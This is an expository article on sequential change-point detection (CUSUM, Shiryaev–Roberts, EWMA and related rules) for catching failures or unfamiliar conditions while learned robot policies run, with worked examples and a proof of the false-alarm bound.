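# Sequential change-point detection for monitoring learned robot policies

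## The problem of detecting a change while a robot is running

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics for detecting, while data are still arriving, that the process producing them has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to industrial quality control. Shewhart plotted measurements from a process on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits, and Page later proposed adding up the evidence from earlier measurements as well. People now use the same mathematics to detect epidemics, intrusions into computer networks and faults in large machines. In all of these uses, the alarm should come soon after a change and rarely when nothing has changed, but making it faster tends to produce more false alarms.

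Robots controlled by neural networks raise the same problem. They work well in conditions similar to those they were trained in, but can fail quickly in other conditions, often with no outward warning.

### Learned policies and unfamiliar conditions

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its actions from what it senses. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network that takes in camera images and joint readings and outputs control targets, such as the next positions of the gripper. Engineers commonly train the network on demonstrations, in which a human operator steers the robot through a task such as folding clothes or making coffee. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces the operator's actions. The most capable manipulation policies, called vision-language-action models, start from large models of images and text and also take an instruction in words. According to Agia's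 Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), even these policies remain highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and to the phrasing of the instruction.

A rollout, or episode, is one run of a policy on a task from start to finish. During a rollout, the robot observes its surroundings, the network produces a short sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first few, and the cycle repeats. Each action therefore affects the next observation. A small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration contained, where the next error is likely to be larger.

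Roboticists call unfamiliar conditions "out of distribution", but Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no agreed definition. They describe two meanings. In the first, the data a robot meets in deployment follow a different probability distribution from its training data, as when engineers train a delivery drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. In the second, an input is out of distribution if a particular model can't be trusted on it. The two meanings can give different answers, because a model may predict badly on a rare input even when training and deployment follow the same distribution.

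Change detection compares distributions. The nominal distribution is the one that observations follow while the policy runs in familiar conditions, and conditions are out of distribution when the observations follow a different one. This definition does not depend on whether the robot succeeds or fails. Engineers usually estimate the nominal distribution from successful rollouts of the finished policy rather than from demonstrations, because a robot under its own control does not move exactly as the demonstrators did.

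### A change, an error and a failure

Describing a robot as "failing out of distribution" conflates three events: the conditions change, the policy starts to go wrong, and the task fails. These often happen in that order, but any of them can happen without the others.

Novelty is often harmless. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested π0, a vision-language-action model, on simulated manipulation tasks. It succeeded in 94.2% of rollouts in the original scenes, 79.6% under changed lighting and 15.8% from a different camera viewpoint. A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in every rollout with new lighting or a new viewpoint, and about four in five of the alarms under new lighting would interrupt a robot that was going to succeed. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that, for the drone, failing to detect an unfamiliar species of bird in the distance matters far less than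 failing to detect a nearby tree.

A policy can also go wrong in a setting it knows and still finish the task. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether policies can resume a task after such errors, defines an execution deviation as a state in which the robot's own earlier actions or contacts have disrupted progress but the task remains possible. Failed grasps are a common example. In 55 of the 75 pick-and-place episodes that *VLCP* (2026) examines, the gripper closed at the object at least once but the object stayed on the surface. In one of those 55, the robot tries again and drops the object into the basket, so an error need not end in failure. The controller in these episodes rewrites its own code as it runs, which a fixed policy cannot do, so the figures are little evidence of how often ordinary policies recover.

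The remaining case is failure in familiar conditions. In the unaltered scenes, π0 still failed about 6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues name slipping contacts, blocked views and accumulating control errors as frequent causes. Their test set for a block-stacking task on a physical robot contains 25 failures, all with ordinary arrangements of blocks. They paired these with 25 successes, so the set does not give a failure rate. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, count a rollout as failed if the robot does not finish within a fixed number of steps, so a slow execution can fail even if it contains no identifiable mistake.

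An error can also cause novelty. *RESETTLE* (2026) illustrates rollouts in which a bad grasp leaves the robot in an unfamiliar configuration, where the policy's further actions no longer advance the task.

Researchers disagree about which of these events should set off the alarm. Zhang and colleagues want alarms for failure only, because taking over from a robot that is coping is disruptive. Kang and Seo (2026), whose *CUSP* addresses off-road driving, agree that novelty is the wrong target, because unfamiliar terrain may be safe and familiar terrain may become unsafe. But they also want the alarm well before the failure, when a human observer would first judge it unsafe to continue. This comes earlier than the moment that person grabs the controls. Römer and colleagues compromise by requiring both a run of unfamiliar observations and persistent uncertainty in the policy's actions.

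Where the change point falls depends on which number the monitor computes, because statistical theory concerns only changes in that number's distribution. The change point falls where the conditions change if the number measures how unusual the images are, but probably closer to the policy's first errors if it measures uncertainty in the actions. A guarantee of quick detection therefore applies to failure only to the extent that the number shifts when failure approaches.

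### The formal problem

At each time step the monitor produces an anomaly score, a number that tends to be higher when conditions differ from normal. The distribution of the scores X₁, X₂, X₃, … changes at an unknown step γ, the change point. Scores before γ have probability density f₀, the nominal distribution, and scores from γ onward have density f₁, the post-change distribution. If the distribution never changes, γ is infinite. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the classical version of the problem, in which the scores are independent of one another and the designer knows both densities.

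A stopping rule decides after each score whether to raise the alarm, and the time of the alarm is τ. The only formal restriction is that whether τ equals n may depend only on the scores X₁ to Xₙ, so the rule cannot use future scores. In retrospective detection, by contrast, an analyst has the complete record, say from a crashed drone, and wants to know when the change happened. An alarm before the change time γ is a false alarm. Otherwise, the detection delay is τ − γ.

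Xie and colleagues show the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms on a simulated stream. The scores are normal with variance 1, and at step 500 their mean rises from 0 to 0.1, a shift too small to see in a plot. CUSUM, a rule that accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, raised the alarm 60 steps after the change with a threshold of 2. With a threshold of 1, it would have given a false alarm at step 112. Whether 60 steps is fast depends on the sampling rate, since they take two months at one measurement a day and one second at 60 measurements a second. The delay on a single stream is also a poor guide to the average delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the same shift with a different rule, which took about 500 steps to detect it.

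From here on, the example has a larger shift. A monitor on a robot reads ten scores a second. The scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean changes suddenly and permanently from 0 to 1.

The example is useful because every quantity in it has an exact value, but real scores are harder to work with. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so their scores move together. Sinha and colleagues add that a vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather on a given trip, whereas its training data shuffled together many trips in many kinds of weather.

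### How much evidence one score carries

The two distributions in the example overlap heavily. A score above 1 turns up 16% of the time in nominal conditions and 50% of the time after the change, so it points toward a change without coming near to proving one. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it points. It is the density of the score after the change divided by its density before:

L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

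For the running example this works out to exp(x − ½), so the log-likelihood ratio is simply x − ½. Two scores show what that means:

| Score | Log-likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = +1 | 2.72 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | 0.37 |

A score of 1.5 is 2.72 times as likely after the change as before it. A score of −0.5 is 2.72 times as likely before the change as after it, and a score of 0.5 is equally likely before and after. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, comparing the likelihood ratio of a single observation with a threshold misses the fewest changes for any given probability of a false positive. Taking the logarithm of the ratio is convenient because the logarithms for independent scores can be added to combine their evidence.

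The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio of a score after the change:

D(f₁‖f₀) = average of log L(X) when X follows f₁

In the example, the average score after the change is 1, so the divergence is 1 − ½ = 0.5 nats, where a nat is the unit of evidence used with natural logarithms. Before the change, the average score is 0, so the average log-likelihood ratio is −0.5. Whenever the two distributions differ, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The standard stopping rules depend on this change of sign.

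For a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean shifts by δ, the divergence is δ²/2. The shift of 0.1 in the simulated stream therefore gives only 0.005 nats per score, compared with 0.5 in the running example. The robot's monitor in that example receives ten scores a second, so it accumulates an average of 5 nats per second after the change. The total in a single second has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats.

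### Why classifying frames or rollouts does not answer the question

The obvious monitor compares each score with a limit without using earlier scores, as Shewhart's chart does. Suppose the limit is 1.64, which 5% of nominal scores exceed. At ten scores a second, this produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, or one in 36,000 scores, the limit has to rise to about 4.03. After the change, only about one score in 820 exceeds that limit, so the average wait for an alarm is 82 seconds.

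Using past scores makes the change easier to detect. The average of the last 50 scores, which cover five seconds, has a standard deviation of only 0.14. In nominal conditions, this average is as unlikely to exceed 0.57 at any one step as a single score is to exceed 4.03. Yet five seconds after the change, the average exceeds 0.57 with a probability of more than 99%. The frame-by-frame check misses this evidence because it considers each score alone. However, Xie and colleagues note that, among rules with the same rate of false alarms, the frame-by-frame check has the highest probability of catching the change at the very step when it happens. It therefore suits large, abrupt changes better than moderate ones that build up gradually.

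Robot behavior is another reason to look beyond single frames. Römer and colleagues observe that recent policies often handle unfamiliar observations when they are brief, but that several in a row tend to cause compounding errors. They also note that actions may be uncertain for a while even in a successful rollout. Agia similarly criticizes detectors that judge one input at a time, because closed-loop failures arise from several errors correlated in time.

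Judging a monitor on whole rollouts can ignore when it detected the failure. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout the highest score the monitor reached in it, then computes how often a failed rollout outranks a successful one. This measures how well the monitor separates failed rollouts from successful ones, but the ranking would be the same if every peak came in the last second, so the paper reports detection time separately. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluations that leave out timing, and counts a detection as early only if it comes no later than a hand-labelled moment of failure.

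Detection time differs from detection delay because it is measured from the start of the rollout rather than from the change. This difference can make a bad monitor look good. Agia counts a warning at any step of a failed rollout as a correct detection, and takes the time of the first warning as the detection time. In the running example, with a limit of 3 on single scores, suppose the change comes 50 seconds into a one-minute rollout that then fails. In about half of such rollouts, a chance fluctuation sets off the alarm before the change. Under Agia's convention, these alarms are recorded as early, correct detections, although in change-point detection they are false alarms.

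### Runs that end and runs that do not

Manipulation tasks run in bounded episodes. For example, a robot has a fixed number of steps to stack some blocks, then someone records success or failure and the scene is reset. A suitable measure of false alarms is therefore the per-episode false-alarm probability, the chance that a normal rollout triggers at least one alarm before it ends. Small per-frame chances add up here too. Only about one nominal score in 740 exceeds the limit of 3, but 56% of normal one-minute rollouts would contain a false alarm. The end of the episode also sets a deadline for detection, so a rule that needs five seconds to detect a change will miss one that occurs three seconds before the end.

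Kang and Seo stress that an off-road run has no natural endpoint and that nobody can reproduce its failures at will, since a real rollover may end the whole field campaign. Failures rarely appear in the logs because the human takes over first. A false-alarm probability per run means little when the run can go on indefinitely, because any fixed limit on normally distributed scores will eventually give a false alarm. Kang and Seo instead count false alarms per hour of normal driving, and tune every method in their comparison to the same target of ten. Their monitor produces two scores a second, so the target allows one false alarm in 720 scores. At the running example's ten scores a second, the same hourly target allows only one in 3,600.

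## How the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules work

The average of the last 50 scores detects the change in the running example within five seconds, but the window length of 50 is a guess. If the change began ten scores ago, forty normal scores dilute it. If a much fainter change began 300 scores ago, a window of 50 leaves out most of the evidence for it. CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule don't require a window length because they weigh the evidence for every possible starting step.

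### The evidence for a change at step k

Suppose n scores have arrived, and consider the hypothesis that the change came at step k. The evidence for it is the likelihood ratio of all n scores together, with the hypothesis of no change in the denominator. The scores before step k have density f₀ under both hypotheses, so they cancel and leave

Lₖ × Lₖ₊₁ × … × Lₙ

where Lᵢ is the likelihood ratio of score i. The logarithm of this product is Zₖ + Zₖ₊₁ + … + Zₙ, where Zᵢ is the logarithm of Lᵢ. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, start from the same ratio, but they count the last normal observation as the change point, so their formulas differ from these by one step.

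In the running example, Z is the score minus ½. Suppose the first three scores are 0.2, −0.6 and 2.6, so that the log-likelihood ratios are −0.3, −1.1 and +2.1. There are three possible change points:

| Change at step | Sum of log-likelihood ratios | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 − 1.1 + 2.1 = 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −1.1 + 2.1 = 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 8.2 |

CUSUM takes the largest of these ratios, 8.2, and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule takes their sum, 12.9. Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2015), in *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification*, describe this difference as an example of a choice that arises throughout statistics, between maximizing over the possibilities and summing over them.

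### From a growing list to one number

The list of candidates grows by one at every step, so at ten scores a second it has 6,000 entries after ten minutes. But each new score multiplies all the old entries by the same factor, so a monitor can update the sum or the maximum without storing the list.

Take the sum first, and call it Rₙ. When score n arrives, it multiplies each of the old ratios by Lₙ, so their total becomes Rₙ₋₁Lₙ. A new candidate, a change at step n itself, contributes Lₙ. Adding the two gives the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion:

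Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) Lₙ, with R₀ = 0

The rule raises the alarm at the first step where Rₙ is at least A.

For the maximum, it is easier to work with logarithms. The new score adds Zₙ to every old sum, so whichever old candidate was ahead of the others stays ahead of them. Its only rival is the new candidate, whose sum is just Zₙ. The new candidate overtakes it exactly when the old leader's sum was below zero before the new score arrived. The largest sum is therefore Zₙ plus either the old maximum or zero, whichever is greater. CUSUM also replaces a negative result with zero, which gives

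Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0

and it raises the alarm at the first step where Wₙ is at least h. Zero is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 1, so it stands for the hypothesis that nothing has changed yet. Cutting off the negative values never alters the time of an alarm as long as h is positive. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) points out that the version without the cutoff is more general, because it also works with thresholds so low that the usual version would stop at the first score.

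### Ten scores through both rules

The next table extends the stream to ten scores. The third score is an isolated spike in otherwise normal data. The change comes at step 7, and the scores from then on are moderately high but lower than the spike.

| Step | Score | Z | W (CUSUM) | L | R (Shiryaev–Roberts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
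| 3 | 2.6 | +2.1 | 2.1 | 8.17 | 12.9 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 1.49 | 12.4 |
| 9 | 1.7 | +1.2 | 2.4 | 3.32 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 3.1 | 2.01 | 91.8 |

With thresholds h = 3 and A = 66, each rule gives a false alarm about once every 118 scores in nominal conditions, or every twelve seconds. That is far too often for a real robot, but low thresholds keep the table short. Both rules stay below their thresholds at the spike and raise the alarm at step 10, three steps after the change point.

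The CUSUM threshold h = 3 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20, less than a third of the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold A. Shiryaev–Roberts needs a higher threshold because it sums the ratios for every candidate change point. At step 10, the largest ratio is 22.2, for a change at step 7. A change at step 6 adds 18.2 to the sum, and a change at step 3, where the spike was, adds 14.9.

CUSUM also estimates when the change happened. W was last at zero at step 6, so the most likely change point is step 7, which is correct here. Du and colleagues consider this one of CUSUM's practical attractions, because an engineer can read the estimate off a plot. R also rises after a change, but a plot of it gives no comparable estimate of when the change happened.

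A single extreme score can trigger either rule. With these thresholds, one score of 3.5 would set off CUSUM even if its statistic were at zero. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, describe a remedy for data with occasional outliers, which is to ignore a single score more than about four standard deviations from normal but raise the alarm if two occur in a row. They advise against using it routinely because outliers are themselves a sign that something is wrong.

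### What the reset does

Without the reset, CUSUM would be a running total of all the log-likelihood ratios since the start. In the table, that total is −1.8 after step 6 and only 1.3 by step 10, too low to raise an alarm. The problem gets worse the longer the robot runs normally, because each nominal score adds −0.5 on average. After a minute of normal operation the total would be around −300, and after a change it would take another minute to get back to zero.

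The reset removes this debt. W equals the running total minus the lowest value the total has reached so far, counting its starting value of zero. At step 10 that is 1.3 − (−1.8) = 3.1, as in the table. W is usually near zero when the change comes, however long the nominal period lasted. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that a negative sum can be discarded because it means only that recent data look normal.

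More familiar fixed-sample tests fail here because they collect a set number of scores and decide only once. An engineer could repeat such a test on successive blocks of 50 scores, but the change will rarely fall on a boundary between blocks. If it comes ten scores before a block ends, it raises that block's average by only about 0.2, so a test with a limit of 0.57 will almost certainly miss it. The alarm then can't come until the end of the next block, 60 scores after the change.

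Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses an upper threshold, where it accepts f₁, or a lower one, where it accepts f₀, so the number of scores is not fixed in advance. The test assumes that all the scores come from the same distribution. If a robot starts in nominal conditions and the lower threshold is −3, the total falls below it in about a second. The test then ends, and the robot is no longer monitored.

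The obvious fix is to start a new test whenever the old one decides for f₀. If the lower threshold is zero, this gives CUSUM. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes the rule as a series of tests that can end only in an alarm, with a new test starting each time the running total reaches a new low.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule has no reset, but it doesn't build up a debt. Du and colleagues compare it to a savings account. Each period, the customer deposits one dollar, and the bank then multiplies the whole balance by Lₙ. In nominal conditions L averages exactly 1, whatever the two densities are, so the account earns no interest on average and the expected balance after n periods is n dollars. The rule's false-alarm guarantee follows from this fact. After the change, L averages more than 1 (2.72 in the running example), and the balance grows rapidly toward the target A. Periods with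 low L before the change can wipe out old deposits, but they can't push the balance below zero or stop the customer from depositing another dollar the next period.

The account usually holds less than the expected balance. In the running example, half of all nominal scores multiply the balance by 0.61 or less, so it is modest most of the time. Rare streaks of high scores cause the growth in the expected balance.

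### Where the rules came from

Page published CUSUM in 1954 as a scheme for inspecting factory output. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, both Page and Shewhart wanted procedures that were easy to use and worked well, and neither set out to prove that a procedure was optimal. Page's scheme could add up numbers other than log-likelihood ratios, although these later became the standard choice.

Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, started by asking which rule has the shortest average delay for a given level of false alarms. He studied a continuous-time signal whose steady drift changes at an unknown moment. Under certain assumptions about that moment, the best method is to track the probability that the change has already happened. He also studied the case in which the change comes only after a long period of normal running with repeated false alarms,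 for which the best method is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. Roberts independently found the same rule in 1966 while studying shifts in the mean of independent, normally distributed observations, as in the running example. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky credit Pollak with joining the two names in 1985.

### Shiryaev's rule and its limit

Shiryaev's rule requires a prior distribution for the change point, that is, a probability for each possible value before any data arrive. The usual choice is the geometric distribution. At each step, if the change has not yet happened, it happens with probability ρ:

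P(γ = n) = ρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹

The average wait for the change is 1/ρ steps. Let pₙ be the probability, given the first n scores, that the change has happened by step n. The monitor updates it in two stages. First, it allows for the possibility that the change happens at the new step, which raises the probability from pₙ to

q = pₙ + (1 − pₙ)ρ

Then it applies Bayes' rule to the new score:

pₙ₊₁ = qLₙ₊₁ / (qLₙ₊₁ + 1 − q)

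For example, suppose ρ is 0.01 and the current probability of a change is 5%. The first stage raises it to 5.95%. If the next score is 1.5, with a likelihood ratio of 2.72, the second stage raises it to 14.7%.

The rule raises the alarm when pₙ reaches a threshold such as 0.99. The probability that nothing has changed is then at most 1%, so if the prior is right, at most 1% of alarms are false. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule on the running example's two distributions, with ρ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.99. The rule raised a false alarm in 0.56% of runs, and the average delay was 13.9 steps, or 1.4 seconds at ten scores a second.

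The prior is hard to specify for a robot. An engineer may have a rough idea how often a gripper slips, but little idea how often someone will move the lamp or put an unfamiliar cup on the table. If the engineer knows only that such changes are rare, a natural step is to take the rule's limit as ρ approaches zero.

The odds make this easy to work out. The odds of a change are pₙ/(1 − pₙ), the probability that it has happened divided by the probability that it has not. Written in odds, the two-stage update is

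new odds = (old odds + ρ) × Lₙ₊₁ / (1 − ρ)

Dividing both sides by ρ, and writing Qₙ for the odds divided by ρ, gives

Qₙ₊₁ = (1 + Qₙ) × Lₙ₊₁ / (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, the effect of dividing by 1 − ρ disappears, leaving the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that the stopping rules also converge if the threshold is adjusted along with ρ. In the limit, every step is equally likely to be the change point, so the sum gives all candidates equal weight.

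When changes are rare, the odds that one has happened are approximately ρR. If a robot meets a change once an hour on average, ρ is 1/36,000, and the final value of R in the table, 91.8, gives odds of about 1 to 400. The alarm at step 10 was correct, but on that evidence alone, a false alarm was far more likely. A change would be as likely as not only once R reached about 36,000.

### Head starts

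Both rules start from zero, which suits a robot that begins in normal conditions. But a robot may begin a rollout with the camera already knocked out of place, so the change point is step 1 and there is no nominal period. The same can happen after an alarm if the operator restarts the robot without fixing the problem. A head start, which sets the initial value of W or R above zero, makes the monitor detect these changes sooner.

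Lucas and Crosier (2000), in *Fast initial response for CUSUM quality-control schemes*, first published in 1982, proposed starting the CUSUM statistic above zero. A common choice is to start it halfway to the threshold. Lucas and Saccucci give figures for a version of CUSUM that detects shifts in both directions, with a threshold of 5. For a shift of one standard deviation present from the beginning, starting halfway cut the average time to an alarm from 10.4 steps to 6.35. The average run length, which is the expected number of steps until a false alarm, fell only from 465 to 430.

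The extra false alarms all come at the beginning of a run, because in nominal conditions W drifts down to zero within a few steps and the head start has no further effect. If a nominal run either ends in an early false alarm or continues as though there had been no head start, a drop from 465 to 430 means that about 7 or 8 runs in 100 end early. This hardly matters in a factory that starts the monitor once a month. But a manipulation robot that restarts the monitor with every rollout would face that risk each time, and 7 or 8% could exceed its whole allowance for false alarms.

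In the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, a head start represents the possibility that the change happened before monitoring began. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky derive it by adding a small probability of such a change, r times ρ, to Shiryaev's prior. As ρ approaches zero, the recursion stays the same but starts from R₀ = r. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) obtains the same limit in a more general setting. A head start of 20 therefore assumes that the change is as likely to have happened before monitoring began as during the first 20 steps.

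A head start also brings false alarms sooner. With a head start of r, the expected value of R after n nominal steps is n + r instead of n. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) shows that the average run length to a false alarm therefore falls by about r steps, provided r is not too large. With A = 66, a head start of 20 would reduce it from about 118 steps to 98. Polunchenko (2016), in *Optimal Design of the Shiryaev–Roberts Chart*, confirmed numerically that a head start speeds up the rule's early response, as it does for CUSUM.

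### Simpler rules with a fixed memory

Three common, simpler monitors are a threshold on the latest score, a sliding sum and an exponentially weighted average. They give old scores weights that are fixed in advance, whereas the weights in CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts depend on the data.

A threshold on the latest score tests for only one candidate on the list, a change at the current step. To match the false-alarm rate of the rules in the table, the threshold would have to be about 2.39. The spike at step 3 would then cause a false alarm, and none of the four scores after the change would come near the threshold.

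A sliding sum adds up the last w scores and raises the alarm when the total exceeds a limit:

Vₙ = xₙ₋w₊₁ + … + xₙ

Here x is the score and w is the length of the window. Averaging the last 50 scores is the same rule with w = 50, except that the sum is divided by 50. The sliding sum, too, considers only one candidate, a change exactly w scores ago. It also gives each score full weight until the score leaves the window and none afterwards, so the sum can fall just as a change begins. With a window of four, the sum in the table is 1.6 at step 6. At step 7, the first high score after the change enters the window but the spike leaves it, and the sum falls to 0.3. CUSUM can be thought of as a sliding sum whose window begins at the last reset, so the window stays short after normal data and lengthens as evidence accumulates.

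An exponentially weighted average moves a fixed fraction λ of the way from its old value toward each new score:

Eₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Eₙ₋₁

The latest score has weight λ, and each earlier score has 1 − λ times the weight of the one after it. With λ = 0.25, the weights are 0.25, 0.19, 0.14 and so on. If λ is 1, the rule is a threshold on the latest score. Smaller values smooth out more noise. For independent scores with variance 1, the variance of the average approaches λ/(2 − λ), which is 0.14 when λ is 0.25. Roberts introduced this rule too, in 1959.

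Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between the exponentially weighted average and CUSUM over a wide range of settings. In one example, they ran the average on 19 simulated observations whose mean rose by about one standard deviation after the tenth. It raised the alarm at observation 16, as CUSUM had on the same data, while a threshold on the latest score raised no alarm.

CUSUM and the exponentially weighted average differ, however, when a change follows a run of unusually low scores. The exponentially weighted average has no reset, so it starts below normal and takes longer to reach the alarm limit. In one of Lucas and Saccucci's settings, the mean time to detect a shift of one standard deviation was 10.1 steps when the weighted average started at its normal level and 13.3 when it started close to the opposite limit. They consider such a start highly unlikely. CUSUM for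 upward shifts avoids this delay because low scores can't take W below zero.

### The reference value k

CUSUM as defined so far needs a log-likelihood ratio for each score. For a shift in the mean of normally distributed scores, it reduces to something simpler. If the variance is 1 and the mean rises from 0 to δ, the log-likelihood ratio is

Z = δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2)

The factor δ only changes the units, so the monitor can drop it and divide the threshold by δ as well. This leaves the form that engineers usually program:

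Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k), with k = δ/2

The constant k is the reference value. In the running example δ is 1, so k is ½ and S is identical to W.

Real anomaly scores rarely have mean 0 and variance 1, so the engineer first subtracts the nominal mean and divides by the nominal standard deviation. Suppose a monitor's scores average 4 in normal conditions, with a standard deviation of 2, and the engineer wants to detect a rise to 7. The rise is 1.5 standard deviations, so k is 0.75. The sum goes up when a raw score is above 5.5, halfway between 4 and 7, and goes down when it is below 5.5.

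The choice of k therefore determines which shifts the monitor can detect reliably. If the average score rose only from 4 to 5, it would still be below 5.5, so the sum would keep drifting back to zero and any alarm would occur by chance. With a smaller k, the monitor would detect this shift, but the sum would also drift down more slowly in normal conditions, so the threshold would have to be higher to keep false alarms equally rare.

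The recursion for S needs only a score that averages less than k before the change and more than k after it. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, and the engineer doesn't have to know their densities. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is less flexible because it uses likelihood ratios, so raw scores must first be converted, for example by the normal formula L = exp(δx − δ²/2). If the scores are not normally distributed, L may no longer average 1 in nominal conditions, in which case the Shiryaev–Roberts sum grows too fast or too slowly on average even before a change.

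## What a false-alarm guarantee promises

In the running example, CUSUM with threshold h = 3 and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with threshold A = 66 both have an average run length (ARL) of about 118 scores. An engineer may care more about the chance that a false alarm interrupts a 200-step task.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Suppose that nothing ever changes, so that every alarm is false, and let τ be the time of the first alarm. A guarantee can take three forms:

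- A long ARL: the expected value of τ is at least some number of steps, such as 36,000.
- A bounded probability of ever alarming: P(τ < ∞) ≤ α, for some small α such as 5%, however long the robot runs.
- A bounded per-episode false-alarm probability: P(τ ≤ m) ≤ α, where m is the number of steps in an episode.

The average run length (ARL) suits a robot that runs continuously. Veeravalli and Banerjee call its reciprocal the false-alarm rate. If the monitor receives ten scores a second and the operator restarts it after each false alarm, an ARL of 36,000 steps means one interruption an hour on average.

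For short tasks, the per-episode probability is more useful, because an average over 36,000 steps describes a run much longer than a 200-step episode. Quality engineers have the same problem with short production runs. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) replaces the ARL with a truncated average, which counts a run without an alarm as one step longer than the run itself. This average is hard to interpret, because a small change in it can reflect a large change in the probability of a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step of a 200-step run, a truncated average of 200 means that about 1% of runs contain a false alarm, while an average of 182 means that 18% do. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, work directly with the probability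 of a false alarm before the run ends.

Even people who run machines continuously may think in fixed periods. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) quotes a 1985 remark by Yashchin that CUSUM users feel uneasy about specifying an average run length. They typically want a probability of, say, 0.99 that no false alarm occurs during a work shift.

A bound α on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter than a long ARL. Tartakovsky (2006), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, notes that it forces the ARL to be infinite, because at least a fraction 1 − α of nominal runs never produce an alarm. If the ARL is finite, as it is for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with constant thresholds, a false alarm is certain eventually. The strict guarantee makes sense when a single false alarm does lasting damage, for example by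 ending an expensive field trial.

### Why the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has an ARL of at least A

In the savings-account picture of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, the balance at the alarm is at least A dollars. Interest adds nothing on average in nominal conditions, so reaching that balance takes at least A one-dollar deposits, and therefore at least A steps, on average.

The proof makes this precise. Write E for an expected value in nominal conditions.

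1. Given the scores up to step n − 1, the next likelihood ratio Lₙ has expected value 1. Since Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Lₙ, the expected value of Rₙ is 1 + Rₙ₋₁.
2. Subtract n from both sides. The expected value of Rₙ − n is Rₙ₋₁ − (n − 1), which is what the same quantity was one step earlier. A process with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. This one starts at 0.
3. By the optional stopping theorem, a player cannot change the expected winnings of a fair game by choosing when to leave, as long as the player must leave by some fixed step N. Let T be the time of the alarm or N, whichever comes first. Then E[R_T − T] = 0, so E[R_T] = E[T].
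4. If the alarm has come by step N, then R_T is at least A. Otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore A × P(τ ≤ N) ≤ E[R_T] = E[T] ≤ E[τ].
5. Now let N grow without limit. If an alarm is certain to come eventually, P(τ ≤ N) approaches 1, and the inequality becomes A ≤ E[τ]. If it is not certain, the ARL is infinite and the bound holds anyway.

The bound for CUSUM follows because CUSUM uses the largest of the candidates' likelihood ratios, which cannot exceed their sum, R. If h = log A, R has therefore reached A by the time W reaches h. CUSUM never raises its alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does, so its ARL is at least e^h.

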